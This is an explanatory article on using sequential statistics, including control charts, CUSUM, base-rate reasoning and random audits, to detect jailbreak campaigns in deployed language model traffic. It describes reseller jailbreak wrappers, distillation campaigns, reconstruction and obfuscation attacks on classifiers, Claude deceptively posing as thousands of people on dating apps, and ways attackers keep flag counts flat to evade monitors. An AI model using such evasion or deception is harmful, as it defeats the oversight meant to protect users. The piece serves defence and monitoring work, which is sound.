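# Sequential detection of emerging jailbreak campaigns in deployed language model traffic

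## What a jailbreak campaign is and why one message at a time is not enough

Sequential detection is the branch of statistics for noticing change while data are still coming in. An analyst watches a stream of observations, such as factory measurements or daily counts of a disease, and tries to tell as early as possible that the process behind them has shifted, without raising too many false alarms. The traffic to a large language model is also such a stream, and one change that companies running these models want to notice is a jailbreak campaign, a sustained rise in related attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

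A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. One safeguard is safety training, in which developers teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Another is the guardrail classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads prompts or whole exchanges and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch, but Amazon researchers still found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99%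 of cases, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding and debugging work.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks turn up even in leading models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, to help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, puts the cost of finding one at $58 to more than $14,000 for a low-effort attacker, depending on the model. Anthropic suspects that no provider can achieve perfect resistance at present. It plans to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to rely on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down" the attacks that succeed, though how quickly that can happen is largely a statistical question.

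### Three kinds of campaign

One person trying one jailbreak is an incident. A campaign can arise when many people copy a method from each other, when one organisation uses many accounts, or when a business sells jailbroken access to customers who don't need to know anything about jailbreaking.

Copying is the oldest way that jailbreaks spread. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts from online communities, is named after a family of prompts that users shared and reworked for most of that year. The study traced one cluster of prompts over 276 days and another over 252. *PrompTrend* (2025) followed new jailbreaks across several platforms and found that 42.9% surfaced first on the chat service Discord, where users refine them quickly. Success rates were low, at 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. Low success rates help a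 monitor as well as the model. At 2.8%, about 35 attempts fail for each one that succeeds, so a popular method produces many more failures for the monitor to detect than one that works at the first try.

Copied jailbreak methods also spread between companies' models. In June 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that small changes to a widely known prompt template made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI investigated what it called a "trend" and added safeguards, but the researchers then found other ways around them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the BBC's reporting. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the jailbreak also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok.

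An organised actor with enough accounts can run a large jailbreak campaign even if the jailbreak never becomes popular. The clearest figures come from illicit distillation, in which a laboratory covertly collects a stronger model's answers to train its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes the largest such operation it has measured to Alibaba. The operation used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included the same added instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second. Anthropic also describes a laboratory that began with a trial run of over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then built a larger attack on the few techniques that had worked. A trial run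 that large gives a provider a chance to detect the campaign before the main attack begins.

Kriminal is the most concrete example of a reseller. Its site is on the open web, sells subscriptions for $12.99 to $99 a month in cryptocurrency, and promises buyers an AI with "no filters, no guardrails". On a cybercrime network, its operators deny that it is a jailbreak wrapped around somebody else's model. ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, analyzed the site's code in August 2026 and found that it is. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* identifies Grok as the model behind all chat and agent runs. Kriminal sends the same block of text with every customer's request, instructing the model to ignore its limits.

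There is good evidence that Kriminal uses Grok, because its code names Grok and the tool gave the same answer when researchers asked it to drop its persona. The code also lists Claude for long documents, but Todd notes in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the code is the only evidence for that link. Kriminal's usage figures (over 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users) come from its own dashboard and are best read as advertising. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* described earlier services with much the same business model, which used Grok and the French company Mistral's Mixtral model. Grok's terms forbid both jailbreaking and resale. When SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) appeared, neither company had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

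A reseller can make many customers look like one. Anthropic investigated an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The model's supplier also sees only part of the business. ThreatDown makes this point about Kriminal, whose payment firm can see a payment but not what the customer bought. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that malicious actors seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages of their work. A provider is therefore likely to undercount a campaign's activity.

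### From "is this message harmful?" to "has the rate changed?"

A guardrail classifier judges whether each exchange is harmful, but some operations show almost no sign of harm in any single exchange. In April 2026 Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude, posing as over 4,700 different people, exchanged about 2.36 million messages in two weeks with at least 25,000 users who believed the service was fully human. The instructions to the model resembled those of any role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any one exchange. This counts as a jailbreak only loosely, since the model received little that it should have refused, but it shows that serious harm can be hard to detect from individual messages.

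Looking at one account at a time can also miss a campaign, because an operator can spread requests across many accounts. In another of Anthropic's cases, the Chinese company Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which an ordinary user might send in a morning.

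Davies and colleagues (2026), cited in *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, found that iterative attacks can evade even the strongest defences that judge each interaction alone, and recommended also monitoring whole batches. But when messages are pooled, benign traffic heavily dilutes the attack, a difficulty the same work stresses.

There is some direct evidence that pooling requests across accounts improves detection. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compared a standard monitor, which scores each request separately, with one that also uses clusters of similar suspicious requests from other accounts. With benign traffic at a hundred times the experiment's base level, the pooled monitor caught 85.0% of the misuse and the standard one caught 68.3%. To catch 85.0%, the standard monitor had to flag 9.01% of benign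 conversations, compared with 4.30% for the pooled monitor. The pooled monitor was also faster, with a time to detection of 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. The test used planted attacks, and the researchers say the method helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

Clustering is still a way to judge individual requests, whereas rate monitoring measures whether harmful-looking exchanges have become more common. This is easier in one important respect, because the individual flags can be unreliable. If half of a classifier's flags are mistakes, a single flag is poor grounds for banning a user. But if the mistakes arrive at a steady rate, a rise in the total still means that something has happened, even if nobody knows which flags were right.

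Xie (2026), a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed models call for statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a production line has drifted. The question, in Xie's words, changes from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

Each completed interaction gets a score, Z, which summarises whatever the provider cares about: safety, refusals, accuracy. In the simplest version the scores follow one probability distribution up to an unknown moment, the change point, and a different one afterwards. Next comes a stopping rule. After each interaction the monitor combines all the scores so far into one number, W, and stops at the first time t when

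W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b.

The alarm goes off at that stopping time, and the threshold b controls how often it goes off when nothing has changed. An alarm might lead to an audit, human review, recalibration or the suspension of a feature.

Xie's article is a position piece of a few pages and reports no experiment. It mentions misuse only briefly, as one of the things that may shift after launch, along with model updates and changes in who the users are. The mathematics still applies to campaign detection, because a wave of jailbreaks also changes the distribution of scores. But the alarm also goes off when a harmless software update causes the change. Xie also warns that the simplest version is too simple for this kind of data, because users adapt to earlier answers and successive scores therefore depend on each other. A realistic monitor has to look for a change in how each score relates to earlier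 ones.

### Delay against false alarms

Detection depends on where b is set. A service might handle 10 million exchanges a day, of which a classifier flags an average of 0.05%, or 5,000, in ordinary times. If the flags were independent, the daily count would vary around 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000), and about two days in three would have between 4,929 and 5,071 flags.

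Now suppose a reseller like Kriminal starts a campaign. Kriminal obtained its web certificate on 16 May 2026, and ThreatDown published its research 95 days later, on 19 August. Spread over that period, 18,400 messages is just under 200 a day. If we generously assume that the classifier catches every message, the campaign adds about 200 flags a day. The simplest detector raises an alarm on any day when the number of flags exceeds a fixed threshold. The table shows the results of three thresholds for this campaign and for one half its size.

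| Alarm when the day's flags pass | Average time between false alarms | Average wait, campaign of 200 flags a day | Average wait, campaign of 100 flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,100 | 13 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| 5,200 | 14 months | 2 days | 12 days |
| 5,250 | 12 years | 4 days | 8 weeks |

The detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm. With the line at 5,100, the provider detects either campaign almost at once, but its reviewers also investigate a false alarm about every other week. Raising the line to 5,200 makes false alarms rare, but adds one day to the delay for the larger campaign and ten days for the smaller one. At 5,250, the smaller campaign runs for about two months before it is detected.

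Moving the line only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the provider needs cleaner data or a better rule. Ten days in a row at 5,100 are much stronger evidence than one such day, but the fixed line evaluates each day separately. The classic remedy is CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the evidence for a change. Real traffic also varies more than this example because of weekends, product launches and bursts of related flags, so the false alarm figures in the table are optimistic.

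Rate monitoring suits harms that require a high volume of traffic, because that traffic can be counted. The dating network had to keep up conversations with 25,000 people, distillers want millions of exchanges, and a reseller has to serve paying customers month after month. A harm that requires only one successful answer does not produce this volume.

A provider that wants such an alarm must first decide what to count and work out how likely a flag is to be correct when nearly all traffic is innocent. It can then choose a detector, give it a baseline that follows the normal rhythms of use, and limit false alarms across all the streams it watches. It must also decide whether to watch prompts, conversations, accounts or the traffic as a whole, and plan for an adversary who knows about the monitor and raises the attack rate slowly enough to stay under the threshold. Banks, network defenders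 and public health agencies have faced versions of these problems for decades, and the provider can learn from their experience. Finally, the provider must test the monitor and decide who does what when it goes off.

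## What to count, and what a flag is worth when misuse is rare

A provider would most like to know the attempt rate, which is the share of exchanges in which somebody tries to get past the safeguards, and the bypass rate, which is the share in which somebody succeeds. Logs don't contain either rate, because they don't show what a user intended or whether an answer did any harm. The provider can count classifier flags, refusals, harmful answers found in audits, user reports and banned accounts, but many things besides misuse affect all five counts.

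### Five signals and what else moves them

Classifier flags are plentiful and arrive within seconds, so they are an obvious signal for fast detection, but their counts also shift when providers change their classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that lets through more everyday questions about health and biology. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anyone who measured misuse by counting flags would have recorded a large drop in biological misuse, although only the classifier had changed.

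Many flags also have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic intends Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, because it differs from a real attack only in context. If a security firm signs up a hundred new testers, the number of flags rises even though nobody is attempting a jailbreak.

Refusals come from the model's own safety training, so they shift with every new model version. They are also a confusing sign of a campaign, because failed attempts raise the count while a method that works produces no refusals. If users abandon a failing method for a working one, refusals drop as the harm grows. The count also depends on product design. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic presented the fallback as a better experience for users than an outright refusal. A provider that adopts this design will count fewer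 refusals from the same users making the same requests.

Counting the harmful outputs found by audit comes closest to measuring the bypass rate. Reviewers, or a model that labels content for them, read a sample of exchanges and count the answers that the safeguards should have prevented. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day for content that breaks its rules. In many policy areas, inconsistent decisions on borderline cases and shifts in what people were posting changed the daily results more than sampling error did. A new version of the labelling model or a rewritten policy can also change the figure.

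User reports work badly for jailbreaks because the person who receives the harmful answer usually wanted it. Even on Pinterest, where content reaches people who never asked for it, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A researcher's report can still be very valuable because it may describe a method that no classifier recognises yet, as the Amazon report on Fable 5 did, but counting such reports adds little.

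Ban counts, such as those Anthropic publishes, measure enforcement at least as much as misuse. Bans often come weeks after the misuse, and a provider can close thousands of accounts in a day after one investigation, as the Alibaba operation with its 3,500 accounts suggests. A larger investigations team will also ban more people even if misuse stays level.

Flags are therefore the best series to monitor for fast detection. The provider should count them separately for each classifier version and harm category, and use audits to check what they mean.

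### Flag rates and misuse rates in real traffic

The most detailed public figures on flag rates come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from it. The classifiers mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

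The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because it was so strict. A later version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. The work's best-known figure, 0.38%, is instead the increase in refusals compared with a model without classifiers, or 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The constitution in that test covered only chemical weapons.

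*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of a newer system, which scored live traffic in the background from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that uses the internal activations of the model it protects and needs very little compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more compute. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, the same rate as in the imaginary service with 10 million exchanges a day. Three earlier systems had refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production queries.

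On the imaginary service, replacing the first of those earlier systems with the second would cut the daily count from 7,300 flags to 3,800. The comparison is rough because the systems protected different models in different periods. But the reseller's campaign added only 200 flags a day, so a routine upgrade can change the count many times more than a campaign does.

Flag rates also depend heavily on the unit. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That is up to a hundred times the shadow deployment's 0.05%, but the two figures don't establish that misuse rose. A session may contain many queries and counts as flagged after a single flag, and Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation.

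With a two-stage system, the provider can also count escalations. The imaginary service would have 550,000 a day, with a standard deviation of about 742 from chance alone, compared with 71 for the 5,000 flags. Because the noise is roughly ten times larger, escalations are the better signal only for a method that the first stage catches more than ten times as often as the full system does. That could happen with a new jailbreak that gets past the second classifier but not the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and an external classifier made more independent errors than two external classifiers did, so both counts are worth keeping.

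None of these figures shows how common jailbreaks are. The largest public attempt to count them is *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. It classifies conversations using a toxicity score from 0 to 1. A conversation is an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's text scores above 0.5, a successful one if the model's text does too, and normal otherwise. By this measure, 73,941 conversations (3.3%) were unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 (1.6%) were successful ones.

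This definition ignores intent, which the researchers considered too hard to measure reliably. An exchange of insults can count as a successful jailbreak, and a polite request for a nerve agent recipe would probably count as normal even if the model supplied the recipe. The mix of sources is also unusual. Two collections come from model-breaking events at the DEF CON hacker conference, and another comes from a site where users shared their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". The percentages date from the days of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are no guide to how often people seek dangerous help today.

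One result is still useful for monitoring. In the only collection with dates over a long enough period, users' messages remained about equally toxic throughout, while the answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this change to updates of the underlying models. A count of toxic outputs would have fallen even though users were behaving much as before.

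### From flags to the true rate

Three quantities determine how many flags a classifier produces. Let p be the true rate, meaning the share of exchanges that are jailbreak attempts. The sensitivity, s, is the share of those attempts that the classifier flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of all other exchanges that it flags by mistake. The flagged share of traffic, q, is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

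The first term counts the correct flags and the second the mistaken ones. Solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. Several kinds of work on language models now use it. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in models, uses it under the name "adjusted count method". *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points.

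The correction has two weaknesses. If the flagged share falls below the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number of attempts, and the study of reviewers then sets the estimate to zero. The formula also assumes that s and f are the same for all the data. A jailbreak campaign can easily break this assumption, since a new method may be much harder to catch than the ones used to measure s.

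### Why most flags are wrong

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, set out the basic problem for computer security. The base rate is how common something is before any test, and the fallacy is to forget it when judging a positive result. Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion.

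Suppose 20 records in a million are misuse, and a detector catches all 20 but wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000. It then raises about 10 false flags, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, it raises 14 correct flags and the same 10 false ones, so 58% are correct. If it catches all 20 but wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false flags, and only 2% of its flags are correct.

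Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% therefore helps very little, while the false positive rate determines whether the output is usable. Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and steel mills, which suggested that people stop trusting a device when half of its warnings are false. At the time, nobody had run such an experiment in computer security.

The imaginary service is in a worse position. Suppose that 100 of its 10 million daily exchanges are jailbreak attempts and the classifier catches 90% of them. Then 90 of the day's 5,000 flags are correct and 4,910 are mistakes. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 1.8%, even though the classifier is good by ordinary standards and wrongly flags only about one innocent exchange in 2,000. Catching all 100 attempts would raise precision to just 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, mistakes would have to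 fall from 4,910 a day to 90, or fewer than one innocent exchange in 100,000.

A precision of 1.8% is far too low to justify banning anyone, but the flag is still useful. It raises the chance that an exchange is a jailbreak attempt from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 56, which is a good reason to run a second, more thorough check.

The figure of 100 attempts a day is an assumption, and the precision depends almost entirely on it. If there were 1,000 attempts a day and 90% were still caught, 900 of the same 5,000 flags would be correct and the precision would be 18%. The daily total is 5,000 in both cases, so the provider can't tell from the total which one applies.

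The correction formula gives a reliable count of attempts only if the provider knows the false positive rate extremely accurately. If there are 100 attempts a day, that rate is 0.0491%. The formula gives 209 attempts if the provider's estimate of the rate is 2% too low, and a negative number if it is 2% too high. To estimate the rate to within about 2%, the provider would have to observe about 2,500 mistaken flags, which would take about 5 million exchanges known to be innocent.

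Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labelling model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of what it labels as a violation breaks no rules. When violations are rare, missed ones can lower the measured rate only as far as zero, but false positives can raise it to many times the true rate. Pinterest therefore focuses on reducing false positives when it writes instructions for the labelling model.

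Reviewing a random sample of the flags takes less work. In 500 flags, a reviewer on the imaginary service would find about nine correct ones, which implies 90 correct flags a day, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 170. This estimate is crude, but it doesn't require knowing the false positive rate. However, reviewing flags can't show how many attempts the classifier missed.

### Why the total can still show a change

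The false positive rate matters much less to a provider that only wants to know whether misuse has increased. If s and f stay the same while the true rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the flagged share changes by

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)·(p₂ − p₁).

The number of mistaken flags is large and unknown, but it is present both before and after the change, so subtracting the earlier count from the later one cancels it out. If 90% of attempts using a method are flagged, 200 extra flags a day means about 222 extra attempts, whether the normal level is 100 attempts or 1,000.

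During such a campaign, the imaginary service has 5,200 flags a day, of which 290 are correct. Precision has risen only from 1.8% to 5.6%, so somebody who read 100 flags would find five or six correct ones instead of about two, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. The daily total is 2.8 standard deviations above normal, which is clearer evidence of the campaign than a small sample of flags.

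Mistaken flags still make detection harder, because they cause most of the random variation in the daily total. If the provider could count only the 90 correct flags, the total would vary by about 9.5 a day, and an extra 200 would be obvious. Cutting mistaken flags to a quarter of their current number would roughly halve the random variation, provided that the classifier doesn't lose sensitivity.

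A bigger danger is that the false positive rate may change. If it rose by 4%, from 0.0491% to 0.0511%, it would add 196 flags a day, about as many as the campaign. A popular television series about hackers might cause such a rise. The total number of flags would go up in either case, so somebody has to look at the flags after an alarm to find out why. In a sample of 500 flags, about 28 would be correct if there were a campaign, and about nine if only the false positive rate had risen.

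Pinterest has a similar routine. Errors by the labelling model tend to push the measured rate up, so Dobi and colleagues treat a sudden rise as suspect at first. Before accepting it, they rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the positives that most influence the estimate.

### When flags stay flat or fall

All of this assumes that the classifier catches a good share of the campaign, but a classifier's sensitivity depends on the method the attackers use. The chemical weapons classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* helped block 95% of jailbreak attempts in a test that included unfamiliar techniques, but later testers found ways around classifiers of this type. Cunningham and colleagues describe two. Reconstruction attacks scatter fragments of a harmful request across harmless material, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. Obfuscation attacks get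 the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

Intrusion detection had the same difficulty decades ago. In a large American evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. A new jailbreak method is likely to be hardest to detect when a campaign starts using it.

The table shows how large a campaign against the imaginary service must be to add 200 flags a day, and how many attempts the classifier misses in the meantime.

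| Share of attempts that the classifier catches | Attempts a day needed to add 200 flags | Attempts missed each day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 22 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 19,800 |

A method that the classifier catches only 10% of the time must be tried 2,000 times a day to produce as many flags as 222 attempts by a familiar method caught about 90% of the time. The attempts that the classifier misses are also the most likely to do harm, although the model's safety training will still stop some of them.

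The problem is worse if the new method replaces an old one. Suppose the people behind the normal 100 attempts a day all switch from a method caught 90% of the time to one caught 10% of the time. Correct flags drop from 90 to 10 a day, and total flags drop from 5,000 to 4,920. If word then spreads and attempts rise to 900 a day, the classifier catches 90 of them. Total flags return to 5,000 a day, even though missed attempts have risen from 10 a day to 810.

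So a fall in flags can be a warning, and a provider should use a two-sided control chart, which raises an alarm when the count moves too far in either direction. A chart that tracks only increases would miss the switch to an evasive method. A drop of 80 flags is only 1.1 standard deviations, too small to justify an alarm on one day. Over ten days, though, the shortfall adds up to 800 flags, or about 3.6 standard deviations of a ten-day total, so a detector that accumulates evidence could find it. If the normal level were 1,000 attempts a day, the same switch would remove 800 flags a day and stand out on the first day.

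Most falls will have more ordinary causes, such as a public holiday, the loss of a large customer or a retrained classifier. Some of these are dangerous too. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding software can act as effective jailbreaks. In the earlier round of testing, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A flag count wouldn't have shown that error, because the classifier still flagged the answers, but it would show if a classifier had silently stopped running on part of the traffic.

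*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case involving an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a larger set of the assistant's conversations, a language model judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220, but nobody had connected the judge's notes to the gate.

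The correction formula can't help here, because a detector that never fires has a measured sensitivity and false positive rate of zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero. These were faults in an ordering system, not jailbreaks, but a provider with very few flags should still ask whether its detector would fire if something were wrong.

### How many exchanges an audit has to read

The remedy is to draw exchanges at random from all traffic, flagged or not, and have somebody read them. A random audit doesn't depend on the classifier, so it can find methods that the classifier misses, but it requires reading many exchanges.

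If a share p of exchanges are jailbreaks, a random sample of n exchanges contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a sample of about 3/p exchanges has a 95% chance of containing at least one jailbreak. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so finding no jailbreaks in n exchanges gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Zhang and colleagues used it this way for the quality gate, which caught none of the 23 defects, so its true catch rate was probably no higher than 3/23, or 13%.

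Under the rule, it takes 300,000 reviews to have a good chance of finding a single example of something that happens once in 100,000 exchanges. That is 3% of one day's traffic on the imaginary service, and at a minute per review it would take people 5,000 hours. Estimating the rate to within about 10% requires around 100 cases, and so about 10 million reviews, which is everything the service handles in a day.

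A language model can do most of the reading. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, for about 95% less per label than human review. But because misuse is rare, most of the exchanges a model flags will still be innocent. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent exchanges, a sample of 300,000 yields about 150 mistakes and three real cases, which a small team can read. The model needs to be given whole conversations, because Zhang and colleagues found that automated judging caught faults within a single reply much better than faults that emerged over several turns.

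The provider can also sample likely violations more often. Dobi and colleagues pick items with a probability that depends on how many people saw them and on a risk score from other models. They correct for this in the estimate by giving an item with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth of the usual weight. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. With a tenfold increase, 30,000 reviews would find as many violations as 300,000 would without the risk score.

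Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, but its violations must be much more common than one in 100,000. At that rate, 100,000 labels would include only about ten violations, even with the help of the risk score.

Weighted sampling is better suited to measuring known kinds of misuse than to finding new ones, because a jailbreak that deceives the classifier probably also has a low risk score, so the sampler will seldom pick it. Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, which keeps the estimate correct on average but gives a very large weight to any sampled violation with a low score. In their simulations, a risk score that had become much less accurate made the margin of error 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score made the margin nearly three times as wide as under the recommended setting. A provider that worries about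 evasion should therefore spend part of its audit budget on a plain random sample that ignores the score.

Such a sample won't find a rare method quickly, which is one reason for a provider to also test its safeguards actively. It works better once a method has begun to spread. If 900 people a day use a jailbreak that the classifier catches 10% of the time, the 810 missed attempts make up about 8 in every 100,000 exchanges. A random audit of 37,000 exchanges then has a 95% chance of including at least one missed attempt, even if the number of flags that day is normal.

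A provider that finds one example of a campaign may be able to uncover the rest, if it still has the data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to defend against new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests. A provider with such an archive can search the past month for exchanges that resemble the one it found and estimate when the campaign began.

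## How control charts and CUSUM detect a change

A provider watching a series, such as the daily number of flags, needs a rule for deciding when that series has changed. Statisticians have worked on such rules since the 1920s, at first to control quality in factories, as Polunchenko and Tartakovsky recount in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011). The main rules differ in how much of the past they use and in how much the provider must know about a campaign in advance.

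### Fixed limits and moving averages

The oldest rule is a fixed daily limit, called a Shewhart chart, which treats each day separately. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), its one real merit is that it has the best chance, among rules with the same false alarm rate, of raising an alarm at the moment the change happens.

It is much worse at finding small changes. On the imaginary service, a limit of 5,197 flags a day gives one false alarm a year on average. If a campaign adds 50 flags a day, the daily count exceeds that limit on only about one day in 52.

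The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also takes older counts into account. Each day the provider updates a smoothed count Z from the new count x:

Z(today) = w·x + (1 − w)·Z(yesterday).

The weight w is between 0 and 1. If w is 0.2, today's count makes up 20% of the average, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on. An alarm goes off when Z passes a limit.

Smoothing multiplies the standard deviation of the daily count by √(w/(2 − w)), which is one third when w is 0.2, so it falls from 71 flags to about 24. An extra 50 flags a day is only 0.7 standard deviations of the raw count, but 2.1 standard deviations of the smoothed count. However, the smoothed count responds slowly, moving only about halfway to the new level after three days and 89% of the way after ten. A smaller w makes the chart more sensitive to small campaigns but slower to respond to large ones.

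### CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. Unlike an EWMA, which always gives last week the same weight, CUSUM uses the data to determine how far back to look. It also scores each day's count as evidence for or against one specific change.

The provider measures evidence with the log-likelihood ratio. For each day's count, it divides the probability of seeing that count during a campaign by the probability of seeing it in ordinary traffic, then takes the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the count fits a campaign better and negative if it fits ordinary traffic better. Because the results are logarithms, the provider can add up the evidence from separate days.

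For flag counts, the natural starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events that occur at a steady rate. If the average is m₀ in ordinary times and m₁ during a campaign, a day with x flags provides evidence of

ℓ = x·ln(m₁/m₀) − (m₁ − m₀).

With an average of 5,000 flags on an ordinary day and 5,200 on a campaign day, this becomes ℓ = 0.03922·x − 200. The evidence is zero when x is about 5,099, which is called the allowance. Each flag above the allowance adds 0.039 units of evidence for a campaign, and each flag short of it subtracts the same amount. An average ordinary day contributes −3.90 units, and an average campaign day contributes +3.95.

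CUSUM adds up this evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + ℓ).

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold b. Without the restart at zero, 100 ordinary days would lower the sum to about −390, and a campaign would then take 99 days to bring it back to zero. With the restart, S always equals the largest total of evidence over any unbroken run of days ending today, or zero if every such total is negative, so the provider doesn't have to guess when the campaign began. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (2023) describes CUSUM as a repeated version of a test by Abraham Wald, who founded sequential statistics in the 1940s. In effect, the test starts again whenever the total evidence for a change falls to zero.

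A threshold of b = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ days between false alarms. For one year, b is ln 365, or about 5.9. When S reaches 5.9, the counts since the most likely starting day are 365 times as probable under a campaign as under ordinary traffic. The table shows an invented run in which a campaign begins on day 5.

| Day | Flags | Evidence ℓ | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,031 | −2.68 | 0 |
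| 2 | 4,962 | −5.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,118 | +0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4,987 | −4.41 | 0 |
| 5 | 5,176 | +3.01 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 5,194 | +3.71 | 6.72 (alarm) |

Neither of the last two days reaches 5,197, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm, but together they are enough to trigger one in CUSUM. The sum was last at zero on day 4, so day 5 is the best estimate of when the campaign began, and investigators can start reading the logs from there.

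Staff can run the same chart without logarithms by measuring it in flags. Each day they subtract 5,099 from the number of flags, add the result to a running total that never goes below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 150.

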